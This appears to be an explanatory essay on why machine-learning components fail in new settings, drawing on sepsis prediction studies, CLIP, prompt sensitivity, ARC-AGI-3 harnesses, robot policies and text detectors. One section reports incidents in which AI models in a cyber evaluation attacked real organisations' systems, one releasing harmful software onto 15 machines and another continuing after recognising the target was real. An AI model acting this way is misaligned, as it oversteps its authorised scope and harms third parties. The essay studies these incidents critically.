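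*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared that range with the model's results at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study examined the scores of 27,697 patients during 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

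The researchers also counted the alerts that would result from a cut-off score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The figures in the table below follow from their totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 0.33), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. Of the 843 patients correctly flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway, so many of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information. An alert might have helped the other 183, but staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each of them.

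Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company replied that the cut-off was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that the study had omitted the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have reduced the 1,709 missed cases and would not have changed the AUROC. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients in real time, which would have helped if staff were still paying attention to the alerts.

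### Two definitions of sepsis

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh gave another explanation for the gap. He said that Epic and his team differed over how to define sepsis and when it begins, but he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. Epic had trained the model on hospital stays billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

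This supports Epic's calculation, but it also shows a failure of reuse. In the notation P(y | x), Epic's y was roughly whether clinicians would treat the patient for sepsis and the hospital would bill for it. A hospital that installs an alarm wants to know whether a patient is developing sepsis that nobody has noticed. Using the model as an alarm therefore involves a concept shift, even if the patients are identical. Epic had tested the model against one specification and hospitals relied on it for another, much as Ariane 5 relied on a unit that met the requirements of Ariane 4.

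Singh adds that clinicians miss some cases of sepsis. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the hospital doesn't bill for it, and the patient counts as healthy in the training data. Training then rewards a low score for the kind of patient the alarm is supposed to find.

The first version also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects an infection and starts an antibiotic, the score rises. If the hospital later bills the stay as sepsis, a test that counts this score gives the model credit for a case the doctor had already recognised. The antibiotic is a shortcut that predicts the bill well, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same health system. The model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received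 tests or treatment, but it did no better than chance on data from before then.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition alone can affect measured performance. They ran Epic's second version of the model in the Mass General Brigham health system without showing clinicians the scores, then compared the same scores for 198,494 hospital visits with three established definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under a CDC definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use, and 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports. Changing the definition therefore changed the AUROC by up to 0.09, while the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's was 0.13 to 0.20. The two studies used different versions and definitions, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests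 that the dispute over definitions could explain a good part of the gap, though perhaps not all of it.

Epic adopted the Sepsis-3 definition for the second version of its sepsis algorithm. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first version. Sepsis-3 requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so a patient whom nobody treats still doesn't count as a case.

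### The first version in other hospitals

Michigan might have been an unusually poor match for the model. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital study published in 2023, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, and the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12%, and highest at the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%.

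A high rate of sepsis does not lower the AUROC by itself. A more likely explanation is that patients without sepsis at those two hospitals were often very ill with something else, which made them harder to distinguish from patients with sepsis.

In emergency departments, the alert often came too late to help. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two public hospitals in Houston during 2023. Sepsis occurred in 5,433 visits, but it began within six hours after an alert in only 550 of them (10%). The researchers report a sensitivity of 14.7%, but this leaves out patients with sepsis whose alerts fell outside the six-hour window. About half the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset, and the median warning time was zero. Even these results may overstate the model's performance, because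 doctors could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

A hospital's operating conditions can also change after it installs a model. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the model's sepsis alerts jumped significantly when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled elective surgery.

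### The second version

Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines the outputs of many small decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own records. Epic's internal tests gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition. To compare the sites, they set the model's cut-off at each site so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

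| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits, and the second did better at every site. But all four health systems had fine-tuned the second version before using it, so the study does not show how well it works when a hospital installs it unchanged.

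The same score still meant different things at different sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases. The researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour in such cases. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If the model missed all of them and caught 60% of the rest, it caught about 42% of all cases there.

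The rise from 0.63 in the 2021 study to at least 0.82 in this one overstates how much the model improved. The earlier study covered admitted patients, while the later one also included people whom the emergency department treated and sent home. Most of these people are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 across all visits under Sepsis-3, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. A fairer comparison tests both versions on the same visits, as Wong, Currey and colleagues did.

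In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without fine-tuning, running it silently during 31,951 stays in a Boston-area network of three hospitals. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86, which matches the top of Epic's range. But when they checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%, or from 6 false alarms for each correct one to 24.

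Both results describe the same model and the same patients. The first relies on scores selected in hindsight. For a patient who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but half of these patients left within about five hours, so they had little time to trigger an alarm. The hourly figure is closer to a nurse's experience, because she has to judge each alert when it appears, without knowing what will happen later.

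Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. A hospital's alert settings can therefore remove most of the scores' value even when the model is unchanged.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The missing blood counts in Michigan show that a model's performance can depend on whether the target setting supplies usable inputs. Beede and colleagues (2020) reported the same problem in a trial at clinics in Thailand of a system that screens photographs of the retina. Lighting, image quality and internet connectivity determined the outcome of the trial.

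A test on clear photographs cannot measure such losses. Suppose a network detects 90% of eye disease in clear photographs, but one photograph in five is too dark to use and those patients go home without another check. The clinic then detects only 72% of the disease, even though the network is still as accurate on clear photographs. Referring the unscreened patients to a specialist would find more disease but would also give the specialist some of the work the clinic had hoped to save.

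### Models that kept their accuracy

Some components do perform well in new settings. Patel and colleagues pooled external tests of Epic's prediction models from 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and compared the results with Epic's own figures.

| What the model predicts | AUROC given by Epic | AUROC elsewhere | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on a hospital ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
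| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The first two models lost almost no performance on average. The deterioration model predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which are less open to dispute than the onset of sepsis when hospitals record them. That may have helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the end-of-life model also predicts death and its AUROC fell by 0.13.

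Part of that fall probably reflects the choice of patients. The end-of-life model had an AUROC of 0.82 among 215,731 people aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two much smaller groups of patients who are harder to rank because they all have cancer.

A model that performs well on average can still perform poorly at individual sites. The deterioration model's AUROC ranged from 0.63, in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients, to 0.85 at one of seven hospitals in a larger study. Patel and colleagues estimate that at least 93% of the variation between results for each model they pooled reflected real differences rather than chance. A hospital cannot assume its own result will be close to the average.

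A modest AUROC also doesn't prove that a model is useless. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's representative describes a study in which the health system MetroHealth improved patients' outcomes by using the sepsis model with a joint team of pharmacists and doctors. This account comes from the model's seller, and the team may have contributed as much to the improvement as the model did.

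Selective publication makes the typical loss hard to estimate. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, which would make the pooled figures too high. The bias could also run the other way, because the failure of a widely used product attracts attention and a hospital whose model works as advertised has little reason to publish its results. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* mentions that some providers had reported success with the tool, but a meta-analysis cannot include a success without published figures.

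It is not clear which bias is stronger. Studies that report every hospital in a network offer some protection against selective reporting, because they include sites with dull or embarrassing results. The study of nine hospitals did this and found AUROCs from barely above chance to 0.72, all below Epic's range. But Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the same version reached 0.84 in one of their four health systems, slightly above that range, among patients who included people sent home from the emergency department.

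### Missiles and wildlife

Evidence from outside medicine is often much thinner. In a frequently repeated example, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second task, while its own confidence was 90%.

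This is an official's recollection, without published data. He did not say how many images the test used, what counted as a correct answer or how accurate the program had been on the first task. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so we can't tell which change caused the errors. The headline is easy to misread, because the 90% was the program's stated confidence on the task it failed, not an earlier test score. If his figures are right, the program was very poorly calibrated, which would worry a commander more than low accuracy alone.

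Murray says that a wildlife model can also work badly while seeming very confident. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue in the journal *PLOS Biology* that deep learning in biology faces a "transferability crisis". The University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think* explains that they use examples from species identification and diagnostic imaging to argue that models that perform reliably in their training environment rarely do so in new places.

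Their examples show that such failures happen, but not how often, so they cannot establish "rarely". The results for Epic's deterioration model are evidence against "rarely" as a general rule. O'Shea-Wheller's advice to test a model in its specific intended use has much stronger support. The sepsis studies alone found enough variation between hospitals to justify it.

### Sudden failure or gradual decline?

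Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that deep neural networks do not clearly show either feature of brittleness, working well up to some limit or breaking beyond it. He altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, random noise, brightness changes and black patches, each at ten levels of severity. He then tested five standard image networks on them without retraining the networks.

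Accuracy usually fell gradually as the alterations became more severe, though the shape of the decline varied. Under one kind of blur, it fell almost in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. Two of the networks were comparatively robust to changes in brightness and another two to noise, so a ranking based on one alteration would not have held for all the others.

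Lohn did not test people on these images, and he notes that people did better than networks on most alterations in an earlier comparison by other researchers. His evidence that AI performance declines about as much as people's comes mainly from published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. These are the percentages of words that the system and human listeners got wrong.

| Test recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
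|---|---|---|
| Clear read speech | 5.15% | 5.83% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94% | 4.85% |
| European accents | 18.44% | 12.76% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |

Both the system and the human listeners were about four times as likely to get a word wrong with Indian accents as with clear speech. Background noise doubled the human error rate but quadrupled the system's. Lohn warns that the system's training data may have included similar accents and noise, in which case some of these tests involved little or no shift.

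When performance declines gradually, engineers can predict the loss if they can measure how far the new conditions differ from the old. A camera team can estimate how often fog will blur its images and look up the expected loss. The sepsis model's loss is harder to predict this way because the patients in Michigan and what counted as a correct answer were different, whereas fog only degrades the same kind of image. The hospital also faced the full difference from the first day.

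Lohn also objects that the components were not reliable enough even in their source settings. The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 gave the right label as their first choice for fewer than 90% of images. A system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so it would have to be right about 99.999997% of the time to meet the loosest aviation standard he lists, which is no more than one failure in 1,000 hours. Engineers can make a system more reliable than its parts, for example by adding independent back-ups, but the gap they had to close would be very large even before anyone moved the system to a new setting.

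## Are large pretrained models and agents less brittle?

The image networks that Lohn tested in 2020 had learned from a single collection of labelled photographs. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes as a large neural network that developers train on massive and diverse data and then adapt to many uses. Such models may be less brittle because their training covers more conditions. If the training data already include X-rays from both hospitals, for example, moving a detector from one to the other doesn't take it outside its source setting. Broad training may thus make unfamiliar conditions rarer without making a model better at coping with them.

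### CLIP and the breadth of its training data

The best-known early evidence came from CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it to match each of 400 million images from the internet to its accompanying text. To sort photographs into classes, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the description that fits the image best. It needs no labelled examples from a benchmark's training set.

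The researchers compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. These are the percentages of images that each classified correctly.

| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings and positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
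| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

The two models scored the same on ImageNet, so CLIP's lead on the other tests is a large gain in effective robustness. But only ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet. CLIP learned from the internet, which has many sketches and cartoons, so some of these tests may not have been new settings for it.

Radford and colleagues looked for copies of test images in CLIP's training data. Across 35 datasets the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed the measured accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so copies explain little of CLIP's performance. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed training images that closely resembled the test images and trained CLIP again. Its overall performance remained high. For *In Search of Forgotten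 Domain Generalization* (2024), they separated natural photographs from renditions such as cartoons and trained models on one style at a time. Performance on the missing style fell substantially. Much of CLIP's skill with cartoons therefore comes from having seen other cartoons, even if none of them closely resembled the one being tested.

CLIP's results on handwritten digits support this explanation. It read only 88% of them correctly, fewer than a simple statistical model working directly on the pixels. The CLIP paper reports that almost nothing in the training data resembled those digits. It concludes that CLIP did little to solve brittle generalisation, and that the approach was instead to avoid the problem, in the hope that a large enough dataset would cover everything.

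### Wording, length and turns

People usually adapt a language model to a task by writing a prompt, so the prompt's layout, length and order of information are all operating conditions. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only formatting details, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a question and its answer. For one model, LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy on a task could differ by up to 76 percentage points between formats that mean the same to a reader.

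That is an extreme case on an old model, and some of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation came from scoring rules that rejected correct answers when they were worded unexpectedly, and it shrank substantially when another language model judged the meaning of the answers. This is reassuring if a person reads the output. But if a firm's software extracts answers with an equally rigid rule, it will miss correct ones when the format changes.

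Models can also become less accurate when their input is long. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared few words with it. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden because it cannot find the answer by matching words. GPT-4o scored 99.3% with short texts and 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), although its developer advertised a capacity of 128,000. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that working with a fuller context can still slightly impair a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no separate figure for this effect.

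Users also tend to explain what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic into several pieces. The model received either the whole instruction at once or one piece per turn from a simulated user. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction came over several turns. When a single message contained all the pieces, performance was still about 95% of its level with the original instruction, so most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several turns, and little from the splitting itself.

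Repeated runs of each conversation made it possible to distinguish a loss of ability from a loss of consistency. A model's score in its better runs fell by only about 15%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then built on that answer even when later messages contradicted it. A competent person would ask a question or start again, so this counts as brittleness. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the loss may be smaller in current ones.

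### One model, two harnesses

Recent results on a set of simple games show that a model's memory of a long task also depends on its harness. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as unfamiliar, abstract and turn-based. They come without instructions, so an agent has to discover what its actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. The score compares an agent's actions with a human baseline rather than just measuring the share of games completed.

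When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model on two harnesses. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
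| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The harnesses differ by 36 points when both use maximum effort and by 45 when both use high effort. The model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the standard harness.

The harnesses differ in what they preserve between moves. The standard one carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning, which outsiders cannot read, and summarises long histories (compaction). Suppose an agent works out after twenty moves that stepping on a purple tile reverses its controls, but leaves this out of its notes. It would have to rediscover the rule on the standard harness, whereas its earlier reasoning would still be available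 on the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had reported the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models and runs its own products with reasoning retained, so the official harness was in effect a new target setting.

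OpenAI therefore considers its own settings the better guide to real use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Ranking models requires one harness for all of them, but a firm that plans to use Astra needs to know how it performs in the firm's own harness, which may resemble neither OpenAI's nor ARC Prize's. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

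The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The same article reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so the effect is not limited to OpenAI's models.

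Even the lower figure is good evidence that newer models cope better with unfamiliar tasks, because GPT-5.5, a slightly older model, had scored only 0.4%. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The standard harness also erased the model's reasoning after each move, a handicap the human players didn't have.

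### Robots when the scene changes

Robots are a harder test because objects move and cameras shift. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) examined 17 robot policies, which are learned components that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of the 17 were built on large pretrained models. The original LIBERO benchmark is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, and many policies now score close to 100% on it.

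The researchers altered eight of these tasks in 42 ways. Before the robot started, they made 22 kinds of change, such as moving the object, adding clutter, shifting the camera or rewording the instruction. During the task, they made the other 20, such as moving the object while the robot reached for it or delaying the robot's camera images. Reviewers watched recordings of every altered task to check that it was still possible. Success fell by 25 to 42 percentage points on average with changes made beforehand, and by 17 to 33 with changes made during the task.

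Policies with nearly equal scores on the original tasks differed widely on the altered ones, as the underspecified image networks had:

| Policy | Original tasks | Changed beforehand | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

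These averages combine very different results for different kinds of change. In a closer study of five policies, briefly blocking the camera's view of the object left success at 89% to 96%, while moving the object as the robot approached reduced it to between 5% and 50%. This pattern would make sense if the policies mostly repeated a learned movement, which needs the object to be in its usual place but doesn't need a clear view of it. The study also reports policies reaching for an object's old position and carrying out the usual grasp after someone had removed the object, but cautions that such observations do not prove memorisation.

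Changes in timing lowered success rates the most. With a fixed delay, or a change in how often the robot received commands or planned its next actions, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in 5% of attempts or fewer. The exceptions were X-VLA at 72% and LingBot-VA at 87%. For most of these policies, being connected to a slower computer could matter more than which objects are on the table, though an engineer might regard it as a minor installation detail.

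Rewording the instruction did little harm. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, still succeeded in 94.6% of attempts. But models also made nearly identical movements when meaningless text replaced the instructions, so their tolerance of rewording may not reflect an understanding of language. A policy that ignores its instructions will also cope well with paraphrases. To tell whether a policy understands its instructions or ignores them, a tester would have to give an instruction that calls for a different action in the same scene.

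Changes could also do much more harm in combination. Five policies succeeded in at least 87% of attempts when the researchers changed an object's colour, and in at least 70% when they altered the fit and position of the opening it had to go into. If those failures were independent, the policies would succeed in 63% to 87% of attempts with both changes, but they succeeded in only 9% to 13%. All five results are close to one in eight, so one of the eight tasks may account for most of the successes. Other combinations did much less harm. For instance, the policies succeeded in 74% to 83% of attempts with a resized object and a new table surface.

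Pausing the robot after a disturbance raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies, but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. In the experiment, the software already had the timing of the disturbance, whereas a robot in a warehouse would have to detect the disturbance before pausing.

Training on altered scenes also helped. Fine-tuning a policy called π0.5 on eight other tasks, with ten demonstrations of each, raised its average success on the held-out tasks from 47.9% to 70.1% under five pairs of related changes. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the robot's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a shifted camera. As with CLIP, adding a condition to the training data can help a model handle it, though this works better for some conditions than others.

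All of this took place in simulation, and the researchers chose how large to make each change. The average losses therefore do not predict what a particular factory would lose, but they show that success on the original tasks is a poor basis for choosing between policies.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Narrower components built from a pretrained model can be brittle too. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to tell human writing from machine writing. They trained a separate detector on each of four benchmarks and tested each detector on all four. IntelLabs contains peer reviews of scientific papers, FAID contains academic writing, and MAGE and MIRAGE contain mixed texts. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that each detector catches when its cut-off wrongly flags 1% of human-written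 ones.

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

On every benchmark, the detector trained on that benchmark did best, and most of the others did far worse. A larger and more varied training set did not always help. MAGE covers ten kinds of text and 27 text generators, but its detector caught only 53% of the machine-written peer reviews. A detector trained on only 1,000 examples from MIRAGE caught 89%. The MAGE detector did much better on a fifth collection, made up of early ChatGPT answers, where it caught 90% on average.

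A high AUROC can hide the problem. On FAID, the MIRAGE detector had an AUROC of 0.920 but caught only 4.2% of machine-written texts. It usually scored machine-written texts higher than human ones, but enough human texts had extremely high scores that a cut-off set to avoid flagging them missed nearly all the machine-written ones.

In another test, for each of ten kinds of text from MAGE, Shen and colleagues trained detectors on the other nine and tested them on the one left out. Of 5,000 human texts, the detectors gave 3,019 (60.4%) a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written. Nearly all the high-confidence errors were human texts classified as machine-written. A school that treated such a score as proof could accuse most of its honest students if their essays were as unfamiliar to the detector as these texts.

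A few local examples help. The researchers adapted a specially trained version of the detector with ten human and ten machine texts from each new domain, then combined it with the original. At the 1% cut-off, the share of machine texts caught rose from 58.8% to 69.0% on average. But to set that cut-off, a school would also need a collection of texts it knew its own students had written.

### When a test was not a simulation

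An agent can also act on a false assumption about where it is. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three such incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. To test their skill, the company had asked models to break into fictional computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. It told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment had left the internet available, and the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

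Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six were involved in the incidents. It describes the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning that the models were pursuing the assigned task and not a goal of their own. On this reading, the case resembles Ariane 5, where people also failed to check an assumption about the surroundings.

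The company's own account supports this explanation of how the incidents began, but only partly explains why they continued. The three models behaved differently when they met evidence that the systems were real:

- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though Anthropic would have wanted it to stop sooner.
- Claude Mythos 5 recognised early on that its planned action would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation, and released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.
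- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Opus 4.7's conduct is hard to explain by a false assumption that everything was simulated. It might still have acted on another assumption about its surroundings, that it had permission, but the evidence gave it reason to question that. Anthropic concedes that a human participant who went to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise. That meets the definition of brittleness, because a competent person would have noticed the change. Correcting the prompt or the network connection would therefore prevent this particular error, but it would not ensure that a model detects the next such change.

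*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 received the same false information about its surroundings. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a secondary account, the new assessment contradicts the July explanation and treats the models' reasoning as biased. If so, the false information put the models in a position to do harm, but some of them also discounted evidence that it was false.

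## Why can good components make a bad system?

In Anthropic's incidents, the prompt did not match the test environment. Software engineers guard against such mismatches with specifications, which define the correct outputs for each input. A learned component has no complete specification, so components that score well on their own tests can still work badly together.

### Specifications and the tax return

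*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) illustrates the value of specifications with a program that prepares tax returns. One component calculates taxable income, another uses this figure to calculate deductions, and a third writes the return. Because tax law determines what each one should produce, separate teams can build and check the components. If every component is correct for every valid input, the return is correct.

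Specifications also help engineers identify which component to repair. Suppose a taxpayer earned 50,000, but the income component reports 40,000, and the deductions component correctly calculates the legal deductions for an income of 40,000. The result is wrong for this taxpayer because of the fault in the income component. Repairing that component should not make the program worse, though it may expose a bug elsewhere that the first had hidden.

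Engineers use machine learning when they cannot write such rules. No rule determines whether a caption describes a photograph well, and two judges may disagree, so engineers can only measure how often the captions satisfy people. Everyone expects some bad captions, whereas a single wrong tax return is a bug. Even if the captioning system's average score is 95%, the builder of the next component has no guarantee about any particular caption.

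### A captioning system in three parts

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a captioning system that passes each photograph through three learned components:

1. The detector lists words that seem to fit the photograph, from a vocabulary of 1,000, and gives each a score.
2. The language model, a much simpler kind than those behind today's chatbots, turns the words into 500 likely sentences without access to the photograph.
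3. The ranker compares the sentences with the photograph and selects the best match.

The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the picture showed no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model had built an implausible sentence around the word and placed it 108th of 500. The ranker then selected that sentence despite the word's low score. A better output from any of the three components could have prevented the mistake, and no specification determines which one should have prevented it.

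Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector's list wrongly included "computer", and the caption put the bear on top of one. When the researchers replaced the list with a correct one, the caption got worse, describing a person in glasses holding a teddy bear. The language model had rated a bear with glasses as unlikely, so it added a person to wear them.

Nushi and colleagues then measured how much each component mattered. They paid online workers to correct each component's output for 1,000 photographs, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had workers rate the captions. This let them estimate the effect of a better component without building one.

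| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

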